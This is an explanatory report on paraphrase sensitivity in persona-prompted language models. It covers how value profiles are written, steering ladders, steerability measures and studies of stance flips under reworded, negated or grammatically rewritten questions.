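# Paraphrase sensitivity of value-laden answers from persona-prompted language models

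## What it means for a steered model to change its answer with the wording

A large language model, the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to a text called a prompt. The prompt can tell the model to answer a moral or political question from another person's point of view. Suppose a prompt describes someone who "puts tradition above personal freedom", tells the model to answer as that person would, and asks, "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" The model answers no. In a new conversation, the prompt gives the same description and instruction but asks, "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The model now answers yes, although only the wording of the question has changed. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) gives this pair of questions, without any description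 of a person, as an example of two wordings that should get the same answer.

A flip is a change of stance between two wordings of one question under the same description of values. An answer's stance is the side it takes: support, oppose or neutral. Two answers can differ in almost every word and still share a stance. "No, life is not ours to end" and "I would have to say no, though I feel for the families" both oppose euthanasia, so a model that moves from one to the other has not flipped. Moving from "no" to "there are good arguments on both sides" is a flip from oppose to neutral. A "yes" can also express opposition, as when someone answers yes to "Is euthanasia morally wrong?" Moore and colleagues therefore record which stance each answer to their questions expresses. Among their English questions on controversial American topics, "yes" means support only about two thirds of the time.

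A model assigns a probability to each possible answer. It might give "no" a 55% chance under one wording and a 45% chance under another, which would flip its most likely stance even though the probability changed by only 10 points. A larger fall, from 95% to 60%, would leave the stance unchanged. A flip rate counts changes of stance over many comparisons, so it doesn't show how much the probabilities changed.

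### Profiles, persona prompts and default stances

Most people who use an assistant see only their own questions and its replies, but other text usually comes first. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. OpenAI writes the system messages, the developer of an application writes the developer messages, and the user writes the user messages. The developer's instructions outrank the user's where the two conflict, and the user may not know that they exist. Researchers tend to call the standing text at the start of a conversation the system prompt, whoever wrote it. A description of someone's values fits naturally there, with the question following in the user's message.

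That description is the value profile, which *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) defines as an ordinary-language description of the person's values that bear on the task. The person can supply it through a survey, or a second model can infer it from the person's earlier judgements. Profiles vary a good deal in length. The one in the euthanasia example is a single phrase, whereas one of the prompts tested in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) lists 19 values, defines each, and gives each a label, which can range from "Strongly prioritizes" to "Much lower priority".

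A persona prompt is text that tells the model to answer as a person or character. *Prompt Governance?* (2026) describes the practice as giving the AI a persona to embody, and its example is "a helpful assistant", so a persona prompt need not mention values. An application can also show the model a user's value profile and tell it to fit its advice to those values while still speaking as an assistant. The euthanasia prompt combines the two, since it describes values and tells the model to answer as the person who holds them. Prompts also differ in steering strength, meaning how explicit, detailed or insistent they are in pushing answers toward the profile. Only experiments can settle whether stronger steering leads to fewer flips.

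A model's default stance is the one it takes when it is given no profile. Developers may want that default to be neutral on contested questions. The 2025 Model Spec used "Should euthanasia be legal?" as an example of a question on which the assistant should generally present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, though it should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. OpenAI announced a revision on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that, under the new text, the model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively, and that users and developers can still change most of the defaults. These are statements of intent, and OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully match them, so the only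 way to learn a particular model's default stance on euthanasia is to ask it.

The 2025 document also includes an example of steering. A developer's message tells the model to answer from the point of view of someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action. OpenAI treats "No", followed by reasons, as the right reply. Replying that it has no opinions on the subject would be fine by default but counts as a violation here. When the wording changes, a steered model can therefore switch to the opposite stance or return to its default. The developer's message in this example states the stance directly. A persona description such as "Puts tradition above personal freedom" does not mention euthanasia, so the model has to infer a stance on it, and the wording of the question plausibly has more influence on the answer.

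### The question, the profile and the instruction

Three pieces of text go into a steered answer, and an experimenter can reword any one without changing the others.

| Text | One wording | Another wording |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable? | In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable? |
| Value profile | This person puts tradition above personal freedom. | For this person, tradition matters more than personal freedom. |
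| Instruction to adopt the profile | Answer as this person would. | Give the answer that this person would give. |

Published work often uses "prompt" to mean the profile and the instruction together, although some papers distinguish them. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), the persona prompt consists of a series of value descriptors and a guidance instruction that asks the model to answer in accordance with them. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) assigns each persona a set of system prompts, all of which describe that persona and ask the model to express it. The persona expressed in the model's answers is distinct from the prompt that elicits it, so a finding about one prompt in the set need not hold for the others.

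*Behavioral Coherence* (2025), which simulates answers to a survey about abortion, tests the effect of the instruction alone. To check prompt sensitivity, it swaps in a neutral instruction and keeps the survey items, answer options, demographic profiles and text-generation settings the same. Many other changes to an instruction do more than reword it. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) distinguishes "You are a Hispanic woman", which has the model answer as the persona, from "Think of a Hispanic woman", which has it answer about her, and from an interview script in which the persona has already stated her gender. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) separates three easily confused tasks: adapting to a user from a given country, playing a person from that country, and forecasting how people there would answer. An assistant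 adapting to a traditional user may still need to give a balanced reply, whereas a model playing that user should just say no. A difference in stance between those two instructions may therefore only reflect the difference in task.

Profiles raise a similar difficulty, because a small change of words can alter the values described. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) turns respondents' answers to the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire, into sentences for the model to read, using a template meant to preserve the direction of each answer. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a review of research on representing human disagreement, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) ask that the benefit of steering persist under reasonable paraphrases of the condition, meaning the perspective, group, role or value in the prompt. A model could pass that test and still change its answer when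 the question is reworded, or the reverse.

The rest of this report is mainly about rewording the question. A developer or researcher can write the profile and the instruction once and keep them fixed across conversations, but the wording of the questions varies with the people asking them.

### What separates a paraphrase from other changes

A paraphrase rewords a question and is meant to keep its meaning, so the same respondent should answer both versions alike. That consistency matters more than whether the words are synonyms. Moore and colleagues discarded a pair of questions on immigration that at first seem equivalent. One began "Is it the government's responsibility to offer a route to citizenship" and the other "Should the government provide a path to citizenship", and both went on to refer to undocumented immigrants in the country. Someone who thinks such a path is wise policy, but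 not a government duty, could consistently answer no to the first and yes to the second.

Framing changes depart further from strict paraphrase because they alter the emphasis or evaluative tone while keeping the facts. For example, "Is it acceptable for a doctor to end the life of a dying patient who asks for it?" becomes "Is it acceptable for a doctor to kill a dying patient who asks for it?" Human respondents may well react to "kill", and a model that imitates them well might too. The argument that a person with settled values should not react is about how people ought to answer, and tests that use strict paraphrases do not depend on it.

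Two questions on the same topic can sound alike without being paraphrases. "Do you believe that euthanasia should be legalized?" often draws the same answer as the question about morality, yet a person may object to euthanasia on moral grounds and still not want the law to forbid it. Moore and colleagues expect less agreement between such related questions than between paraphrases, so they measure the two separately. They also measure agreement across translations separately. A person fluent in English and German should answer a question the same way in both languages, but if the translation is imperfect, a change of stance could come from the translator's choices as easily as from the model.

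Some changes to a prompt leave the wording of the question intact. Many studies have the model choose from a menu ("A. Yes, B. No"). If the model favors whichever option comes first, changing the order of the options can reverse its stance. Asking for a free-text argument instead of a menu choice also changes the task but not the question.

Finally, sensitivity to wording is different from variation between repeated runs. Language models usually choose their words by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different stances when it is sent twice. If a model answers "no" with a probability of 60% and "yes" otherwise, its answers will differ in 48% of pairs of runs of the same prompt (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). The euthanasia example at the start has only one answer to each wording, so it cannot show by itself that the wording made the difference.

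### Responsiveness and invariance

A steered model should be responsive, meaning that its answers change when the value profile changes in a way that matters to the question, and invariant, meaning that they stay the same when only the wording changes. Let S(q, v) be the stance the model takes on question q under value profile v, with the instruction fixed. Responsiveness requires that S(q, v) differ from S(q, v′) whenever people with profile v would disagree with people with profile v′ about q. Invariance requires that S(q, v) equal S(q′, v) whenever q′ is a paraphrase of q.

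Sorensen and colleagues give an example of the first, asking whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. The model is most likely to answer that the choice is moral under a profile with a "strong belief in individual liberty and autonomy", and immoral under a profile that ranks the collective good above individual needs. The same two profiles should make no difference to a question on which their holders agree. Wu and Bodhwani make a similar point about groups, arguing that steering should leave the answers largely unchanged where the observed differences between groups are negligible.

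A model can easily meet the demand for invariance or the demand for responsiveness alone. A model that ignores every profile and always replies that the issue is complex will never change its answer with the wording, but it is useless as a steered model. A model that reacts to every cue in its prompt may follow profiles but also change its answer when the question includes "in your view". Testing invariance does not require knowing the right answer, because it compares the model only with itself, and it is possible even where the profile leaves the question open. Testing responsiveness requires at least two profiles and some reason to expect that people with those profiles would disagree. Neither test establishes fidelity, which is agreement with what people who have the profile would say.

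People contradict themselves too, which raises the question of how strict invariance should be. Sorensen and colleagues treat each person as having a single correct answer only to the degree that people are self-consistent, and Moore and colleagues gave every paraphrase of a question to the same human participants to provide a human baseline. Moore and colleagues also note that consistency is sometimes the wrong goal, for instance when a model has to represent a varied population of users. This objection weakens the demand for invariance but doesn't remove it. A simulated population should contain people who disagree about euthanasia, but the split should come from their different values. If adding "In your view" to the start of the question changes the split, the simulation is responding to something unrelated to the population.

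Paraphrase sensitivity perhaps matters most directly to people who set their own values in an assistant. Poole and Jahanbakhsh build profiles from a 57-item questionnaire and use them to adapt advice on personal dilemmas, on the premise that values are stable principles that carry over between situations. A user typically asks for such advice once, in one wording, and never sees what another wording would have produced. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people correct the profile a system has inferred about them. Someone who edits a line of that profile, asks again in slightly different words and gets a new answer will naturally credit the edit, even if the rewording caused the change.

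When researchers simulate survey respondents, the wording of the prompt can change the percentages they report. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), which compares simulated with real answers to questions about values, acknowledges that model outputs are sensitive to prompt wording and that there is no consensus on how to find the best prompt. It uses one fixed template so that other laboratories can reproduce the simulation under the same conditions. This is sensible, but a single template cannot show whether an equally good wording would produce similar percentages.

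Answers that change with the wording make scores less reliable for evaluators who test how well models follow profiles. *EVALUESTEER* combines 18 value profiles with 16 sets of style preferences to make 288 artificial users, and tests whether reward models, which score candidate answers during the training of other models, can follow them. If a test of this kind uses only one wording per question, a model can gain or lose credit for an answer that a paraphrase would have reversed.

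## Writing the value profile and checking that it works

To measure how often rewording a question changes a steered model's stance, an experimenter needs to keep the value profile fixed while varying the question. The profile also has to affect the answers, because a model's stance can stay the same across rewordings even if the profile has no effect.

### Forms a profile can take

Many value profiles draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The simpler version has ten values: benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones, such as tradition and self-direction, across from each other. A profile of someone who values tradition could take any of six forms.

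| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Value name | This person values tradition. |
| Described value | This person values tradition. They respect the customs of their family and religion and try to keep them. |
| Demographic or party label | This person is a 68-year-old Republican. |
| Biography | Your name is Ruth. You taught Sunday school for thirty years and still cook from your grandmother's recipes. |
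| Earlier survey answers | Asked how important religion is in their life, this person answered "very important". |
| Value with a stated intensity | This person slightly values tradition. |

A value name is quick to write and easy to vary, since only one word changes between profiles. But the model has to supply the meaning, and everyday usage is a poor guide to some of Schwartz's terms, such as "universalism", which few people would use for a value of their own. A description spells out the meaning. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses Schwartz's own descriptions, so its prompt for power tells the model to imagine being "a person who greatly values power" and then mentions prestige and control over people and resources. However, the model may react to particular words in the description. If a description of tradition mentions religion, the model may oppose euthanasia on religious grounds,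 which it might not do if the description mentioned family customs instead.

Almost any survey provides demographic and party labels, but a model given only these labels must infer a person's values from their group, which invites stereotypes. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, descriptions of values predicted countries' average survey answers with less error than demographic descriptions did. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for 22 American demographic groups in *VALUEFLOW*. They built a value profile for each group from 5% of its survey data and had models predict the group's most common answers. Compared with a prompt that only named the group, the profile raised accuracy from 56.6% to 59.1% for Qwen3 and from 51.2% to 55.7% for Phi-4. The gains were modest, and for Phi-4 the label alone still did better on groups defined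 by education or income. According to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026), introducing the label in the third person, as in "Person X provided the following demographic information", may make a model less likely to adopt the persona.

A biography reads more like a real person, but a model usually makes up most of it. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), a model receives only sex, age, education level and income, and expands them into a biography of 120 to 150 words with a name, race, hobbies, family situation and most memorable experience. If the model gives Ruth a daughter who works in a hospice, the answer about euthanasia may depend more on the daughter's job than on how much Ruth values tradition.

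Earlier survey answers have the advantage of coming from a real respondent. They can go into the prompt verbatim or as a summary. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) tests summaries both alone and with a selection of the respondent's original answers. In the cross-cultural study, sentences describing a respondent's values worked substantially better than the raw answers they were based on.

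Selecting answers causes a particular problem for paraphrase tests, because rewording the question can also change the profile. One version of the digital personas selects earlier answers that share words with the new question, so replacing "morally acceptable" with "ethically permissible" could bring different answers into the prompt. The same could happen with Poole and Jahanbakhsh's method, in which a classifier rates how relevant each of 19 values is to the user's query. The system multiplies each rating by that value's importance to the user and puts the top two values in the prompt. Selection is useful, since this shorter prompt matched users' priorities better than the full list of 19. But a paraphrase test should select once per question and reuse the result for every wording, unless the aim is to test the whole system, including selection.

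A profile can state how strongly the persona holds a value by adding only a word or two. Kim and colleagues use four levels, which are strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects and strongly rejects. This makes it easy to write an opposite profile that differs in almost nothing else. But the weaker levels are hard to interpret. Someone who slightly values tradition could easily fall on either side of the euthanasia question, so if the model's answer flips when the question is paraphrased, we can't tell which answer was right.

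### A ladder of steering strengths

Testing whether steering strength matters requires several versions of one profile, ordered from weak to strong. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of the diversity of simulated opinions, describes each of 20 personas at four levels of detail (Role, Basic, Mid and Pro), with all profiles fixed before data collection. The ladder below takes a similar approach to tradition. From rung 1 upward, every prompt includes the instruction "Answer as this person would."

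| Rung | Change from the rung below | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | The question alone |
| 1 | A person with no stated values | This person is a typical adult. |
| 2 | The value's name, in place of "typical adult" | This person values tradition. |
| 3 | A description | They respect the customs of their family and religion and try to keep them. |
| 4 | An intensity | "Values" becomes "strongly values". |
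| 5 | A priority | When tradition and personal freedom conflict, they put tradition first. |
| 6 | Details of a life | They married in their parents' church and keep the holidays as their grandparents did. |
| 7 | Insistence | Tradition decides every judgement they make, without exception. |

Rung 1 separates the effect of playing a person from the effect of the value. An assistant that stays neutral by default may take a side when it has to answer as a person, whatever that person's values are. Even a "typical" person has values. In the cross-cultural study, Gemma 4's answers as a typical human fell among those of Catholic European countries on a map of the world's cultures.

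The details on rung 6 avoid medicine and death, because a profile that stated the person's view of euthanasia would only test whether the model can repeat it. Rung 7 stresses the value but doesn't forbid neutral answers. A ban would remove one of the three stances, so flips between oppose and neutral would disappear even if the model understood the profile no better. Experimenters interested in a ban should test it separately.

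The experimenter runs every wording of the question with the exact text of one rung before moving to the next. A second ladder gives the opposite profile, using sentences with the same structure but about personal freedom. Each ladder ranks prompts by how explicit, detailed and insistent they are, so the order of the rungs is only a guess about their effects. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's result with 19 values shows that a longer profile can steer less well than a shorter one, so each rung needs its own check.

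### Measuring how far a profile moves the answers

Suppose a model opposes euthanasia under all ten wordings of a question, both with no profile and with the tradition profile. The flip rate is zero both times, and a traditional person might well give those answers, but the model may not have used the profile. Replacing the tradition profile with the personal-freedom profile would help show whether it did. If the model still opposes euthanasia under every wording, its stability probably comes from its default stance.

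This check needs a measure of how far the answers moved. *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a score for how well a prompt steers generated text toward chosen values. In *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (2024), Miehling, Desmond and colleagues define two steerability indices, one for each direction, that compare a model's steered answers with its default ones. Their system prompt begins "You abide by the following principles:" and lists k statements that express a trait, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work." They then ask the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Because the test leaves out the steering statements, the model can't score well by repeating its prompt.

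From the yes and no answers, the researchers estimate a distribution for the probability that the model shows the trait. Let p be this distribution without steering and p⁺ₖ the distribution after k statements in favor of the trait. Let m⁺ and m⁻ be the distributions that would result if every answer showed the trait or its opposite. The positive index is

γ⁺ₖ = [W(p, m⁺) − W(p⁺ₖ, m⁺)] / W(m⁺, m⁻)

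where W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. The numerator is the distance that steering has closed between the model's default and the positive extreme. The negative index has the same form, with m⁻ as the target and statements against the trait in the prompt. Both indices lie between −1 and 1. Zero means that the answers did not move overall, and a value below zero means that they moved the wrong way.

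As a rough example, suppose each distribution is a single number. Without a profile, a model gives the traditional answer to 70% of a set of questions. The tradition profile raises this to 90%, so the distance to the traditional extreme falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and the positive index is 0.2. The opposite profile lowers it to 30%, for a negative index of 0.4. The negative index is twice the positive one, but the positive index could not have exceeded 0.3 because the default was already close to that end. A small index can therefore mean that the profile had little effect on the model or that the answers had little room to move. Dividing the change by the room available helps to tell these apart. Here it gives 0.2 out of 0.3 for the tradition profile and 0.4 out of 0.7 for its opposite, which makes the tradition profile slightly more effective.

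Miehling and colleagues tested six small models from Meta, IBM and Microsoft. With a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved by an average of 0.22 in the positive direction and 0.56 in the negative, while IBM's Granite 7B moved by only 0.05 and 0.16. Plotting the index against k, the number of statements, gives a steerability curve. The curves generally rose with k, and those of the more advanced models rose higher and leveled off sooner, but some dipped in places, most noticeably for Phi-3 Medium. The same plot works for the ladder, with the rung in place of k. A flat stretch would show that the extra text had no effect on the average answer, and a dip would show that a supposedly stronger prompt was weaker.

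The index should average over several wordings of each question. A check that uses only one wording could pass or fail because of the sensitivity the experiment is meant to measure.

### What steering tests have found

In 2024, Moore and colleagues, who found large models fairly consistent across paraphrases when the prompt had no profile, also tested whether naming a value would steer the models' answers. They used a questionnaire developed by Schwartz, in which respondents read short descriptions of people and say whether each person is like them. One item, for self-direction, describes a woman who enjoys being creative and doing things in her own way. The researchers added "Answer according to the value of self-direction" and measured how much this raised the probability of the answer that the model then chose. They did the same with the names of unrelated values and ranked all 12 names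 by effect, from 0 for the smallest to 11 for the largest. The relevant name should have ranked near 11, but the unrelated names had more influence, and the researchers concluded that the models were not steerable to these values.

That conclusion may be too strong, because the ranking can place a relevant name too low when the model already strongly favors the answer that the name supports. Suppose a model already says "like me" to the creative woman with a probability of 95%. Naming self-direction can add at most 5 points. Naming conformity might lower that probability to 30%, which would raise the probability of "not like me" by 65 points and make it the model's choice. Conformity would then outrank self-direction even if the model understood both words. Moore and colleagues allow that models may encode the values in a way that their test did not measure. The test also used only the names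 of the values, and its models (including Llama 3 and GPT-4o) are now at least two years old.

Later studies used fuller prompts and found much larger shifts in the models' responses. Kim and colleagues gave ten models, most of them from 2025, a description of a value and one of four intensities. They tested 32 values on 500 questions. A judge model ranked each response against texts with known scores to place it on a scale from −10 to 10, and the researchers subtracted the score of the model's default response. Responses from Grok 4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 and GLM-4 shifted a long way both toward and away from the prompted values. Those from Qwen3, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss and Mistral 3.1 shifted moderately, and more readily toward a value than away from it. Those from Phi-4 and Claude 4 Sonnet shifted little, and barely at all when the prompt told the models to reject benevolence or universalism.

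How far scores moved depended on the value as well as the model. Conformity hardly moved in either direction, whereas hedonism could be raised but was hard to lower. Security was so high by default that it had more room to fall than to rise. A single average for each model would hide these differences, so the check has to cover the specific value the experiment uses.

Models' judgments of responses also depend on how the judging prompt is worded. When Kim and colleagues had models rate texts directly on the 20-point scale, paraphrasing the prompt changed the rating by 3.6 points on average. Ranking texts against each other reduced the change to 2.3 points, which could still hide a small steering effect.

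Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) compared opposite personas in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They wrote scenarios in which two of Schwartz's values conflict, such as a plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism, which sets security against self-direction. Each model answered once without a persona, once as someone on the side of the value in question (a security official) and once as someone on the other side (a civil-rights activist). GPT-4o then rated, on a six-point scale, how closely each answer resembled one from a person who holds the value. If steering works, the "pro" persona should score above the neutral prompt and the "con" persona below it. This order held strictly in 93 of 100 combinations of ten models and ten values, with four ties and three small reversals. The pro persona scored an average of 2.46 points higher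 than the con persona.

The personas made this a fairly easy test. One is a strategist "focused on maximizing state power and resource control", which comes close to telling the model what to argue. The test also checks only the order of the scores, not the size of the gaps between them. This may partly explain why Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on all ten values although its predecessor was among the least steerable models in the study by Kim and colleagues. Each score averages over five wordings of a scenario, so the result shows that personas shift answers on average, but not that any single answer would stay the same if the scenario were reworded.

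Zhang and colleagues also tried an instruction, much like rung 7, that tells the model to act as an individual whose decisions are strictly governed by a "single supreme principle". They gave it to GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max for each of the ten values, and the chosen value ranked first in all 20 cases. It had already ranked first in two, but the others include hedonism for GPT-5.2 and power for Qwen3-Max, which had both ranked last.

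Insisting that a model follow the values in its prompt was much less effective when the prompt listed many of them. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs, and derived a ranking for each model. They then put the model's own ranking in its system prompt, defined every value and told the model always to follow the higher-ranked one. They compared this ranking with the priorities implied by the model's choices in a large set of dilemmas. The prompt modestly improved the match for a few models, including Ministral 3B and Gemma 3 4B, but worsened it for many others, including every Claude model tested. Reluctance to adopt someone else's values can't explain this, because each ranking came from the model itself.

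The number of values is a more likely explanation. Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such prompts improved the match by about 23% for a set of three values but only 4% for a set of six. Kim and colleagues found that when a prompt set targets for five values at once, the value with the strongest positive target largely determined the result. Part of the failure in *Mind the Gap* may also come from the measurement, since another model labeled which values each action served. If the tested model associated the actions with different values, it could follow its ranking exactly and still appear to ignore it.

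This evidence favors a profile for paraphrase experiments that describes one value, or sets one value above another, over one that ranks many values. The experimenter should choose questions on which the model's default answer can still shift, run both the profile and its opposite, and decide in advance how large a shift counts as success. The experimenter should report combinations of model and value that fall short in a separate column of the results. Phi-4 told to reject benevolence would probably be one of these.

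## Producing paraphrases that keep the meaning

Once an experimenter has a working profile, they need several wordings of each question. More varied wordings make a harder test, but they also make it more likely that one of them changes the question's meaning.

### Ways to reword a question

The smallest change affects only the lead-in, the words that ask for an opinion. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) wrote ten lead-ins for a political questionnaire, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "What is your view", and left the propositions unchanged. This preserves each proposition's meaning, but the task can change. One lead-in asks how the model "perceives" a proposition, which could ask for a description as much as a judgment. With a steered model, "in your view" could also address either the assistant or the person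 it is playing, so it is safer to use "you" in every wording or in none.

Replacing words with near-synonyms changes the meaning of a question. Moore and colleagues' dataset has several versions of a question about whether the benefits of nuclear energy outweigh its "potential risks", "possible dangers" or "potential cons". Cost, for example, is a con but hardly a danger. Changes to words of degree are easier to overlook. Another question is whether income inequality is "a significant contributor" to social problems, or, in a different version, whether the problems are "largely due to" it. Someone who blames inequality for a fifth of these problems could answer yes to the first version and no to the second. Even so, income inequality was among the topics on which the models' answers varied least between paraphrases, so a loose paraphrase doesn't always change a model's answer.

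GPT-4 wrote those versions. Moore and colleagues told it to ask the same thing each time, avoid biasing the result in any direction, and make sure that a yes to the original would still be a yes. A language model can rebuild the whole sentence, which gives more variety than swapping words but leaves more room for error. For example, two of GPT-4's versions of one question are "Can censorship be justified when used by governments for national security purposes?" and "Should governments be allowed to employ censorship for the sake of national security?" A person might answer yes to the first and no to the second because they think censorship can be justified in wartime but don't trust governments with the power. A model can also produce wordings in bulk, and Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, had one write 100 versions of each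 item. It is probably best to use a model from a different family than the one under test, because the tested model may handle its own family's phrasing unusually well.

Back-translation sends the question into another language and then back into English, without showing the second translator the original. The experimenter has little control over how much changes. The usual German word for euthanasia, *Sterbehilfe*, literally means "help with dying" and also covers assisted suicide and the withdrawal of treatment. A question about euthanasia can therefore come back as a question about assisted dying, in fluent English that shows no sign of the change.

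### Rewrites that change only the grammar

A controlled grammatical rewrite changes a sentence's construction but keeps nearly all its words. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, tested four such rewrites and two that reverse the meaning. They used 239 policy statements from ProbVAA, a dataset drawn from European voting-advice websites. The table shows each rewrite of the statement "Cities should permit Sunday shopping" and the typical shift that kind of rewrite caused in the study, in points on a seven-point agreement scale.

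| Rewrite | Example | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support verb | Cities should give permission for Sunday shopping. | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Passive | Sunday shopping should be permitted by cities. | 1.11 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Wh-cleft | What cities should permit is Sunday shopping. | 1.20 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.57 |
| It-cleft | It is Sunday shopping that cities should permit. | 1.23 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.60 |
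| Negation | Cities should not permit Sunday shopping. | 1.74 | 1.58 | 1.17 | 1.07 |
| Opposite | Cities should prohibit Sunday shopping. | 2.06 | 1.64 | 1.20 | 1.03 |

ProbVAA already contained the negations and opposites. Qwen3 8B wrote the other four types of paraphrase under strict rules. For example, a passive had to keep every name, number and modal verb, and an it-cleft had to emphasize a phrase copied word for word from the original. The model could mark a statement as unsuitable, and the researchers checked all the results by hand. This left 238 wh-clefts and 236 it-clefts, but only 194 passives and 122 support-verb versions.

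The prompt gave the models no value profile but told them that they were a voter giving opinions. Each model rated each wording 30 times. The typical shift is the root mean square, over all statements, of the difference between the average ratings of the original and the rewrite. Random variation is too small to explain the shifts. Two single ratings of the same wording typically differed by between a quarter and just over half a point, and averaging 30 ratings cuts that to about a tenth of a point or less.

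Huang and colleagues treat the larger shifts for negations and opposites as errors. That makes sense only if they reversed the scale for those statements before comparing ratings, because a coherent model's raw rating should change a great deal when the statement is negated. Their published formula does not include this step, so flip rates are safer evidence for these two rewrites. They counted a flip when the model took a clear stance on the rewrite that contradicted its stance on the original, and they excluded pairs in which either wording drew a neutral or uncertain response. Depending on the rewrite, the flip rate ranged from 3.5% to 27% for Gemma 3 4B, 0% to 19% for Gemma 3 12B, 0% to 23% for the smaller Qwen3 model, and 0% to 14.3% for the larger one. The meaning-reversing rewrites caused the most flips, and support verbs caused the fewest.

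The larger models flipped less often, partly because they leaned clearly one way on fewer statements. Gemma 3 4B did so on nearly every statement, while Gemma 3 12B did so on only slightly more than half. Combining two rewrites generally raised the flip rate. When both rewrites preserved the meaning, the larger models still flipped in no more than 3.1% of pairs, compared with 6.8% to 16.7% for the smaller ones. Combining negation with a wh-cleft produced far more flips, from 28.6% for Qwen3 14B to 48.3% for Qwen3 4B.

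Even a purely grammatical change can affect meaning slightly. "It is Sunday shopping that cities should permit" suggests that there are other things cities should not permit, and a respondent may disagree with that. In all four models, both clefts shifted ratings more than the passive did. This fits the idea that the added contrast affected the ratings, but the clefts may also have shifted them just because the wording is unusual. The researchers accept that the paraphrases may still change the meaning slightly.

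They also looked inside the models for the point at which the wording affects the answer. A language model passes its prompt through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a set of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. In activation patching, the researchers saved the activations from a run on the original statement and copied one of them into a run on the rewritten statement. They then measured how far the ratings returned to those for the original:

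R = 1 − d₁/d₀

Here d₀ is the Wasserstein distance between the rating distributions for the two wordings, and d₁ is the distance between the original and patched distributions. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the original ratings, and 0 means it had no effect.

All the patches were at the last position in the prompt, just before the rating. Copying the full output of a middle or later layer restored the ratings best. Each layer has two main parts, an attention step that gathers information from other positions and a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. Copying the output of only one part had much less effect, and in the larger models it mainly moved ratings toward neutral.

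This finding does little to explain why models are sensitive to wording. By the later layers, the last position already holds most of the information that determines the rating, so copying it should restore the rating whatever caused the change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the place where a patch is sufficient to restore the answer may not be where the sensitivity originates. The results for meaning-preserving rewrites also come only from the two 4B models, because the larger ones flipped too rarely. For negations and opposites, the researchers patched pairs in which the model had correctly reversed its stance, and found much the same pattern. Mistaken and correct changes of stance therefore seem to reach the output by a similar route.

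### Negated and inverted statements

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, built ProbVAA to test whether models hold stable political views. Its statements come from questionnaires that helped voters in seven European countries find the party closest to them. ChatGPT wrote three paraphrases of each statement, and native speakers wrote a negation, which adds a word such as "not", and an opposite. To write the opposite, they changed the main verb if they could, then tried the key adjective, and otherwise made the smallest change that would invert the meaning. A translation program put the statements, negations and opposites into English.

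These additions expose a model that agrees with everything. If such a model is asked whether cities should permit Sunday shopping, it agrees with the statement and every paraphrase of it, so its flip rate is zero. Adding paraphrases would not reveal the problem, because a coherent respondent who agrees with one should agree with all of them. The problem shows when the model also agrees that cities should *not* permit Sunday shopping. This bias can also look like a political opinion, since left-wing and centrist parties tended to agree with the statements in ProbVAA and a model that always agrees would appear to side with them. Ceron and colleagues therefore compared the models with simulated ones that always agree or always disagree.

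The researchers also compared the models with six students, who answered 50 of the statements along with a paraphrase, the negation and the opposite of each. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of answers always match, about 0 when they match only as often as expected by chance, and as low as −1 when they always differ. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations.

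| Respondent | Paraphrases | Negations | Opposites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but did much worse on negations and opposites. These models are now old, but the lesson about test design still holds. The students' scores suggest that people also find negations hard, or that some respondents reject both a statement and its negation.

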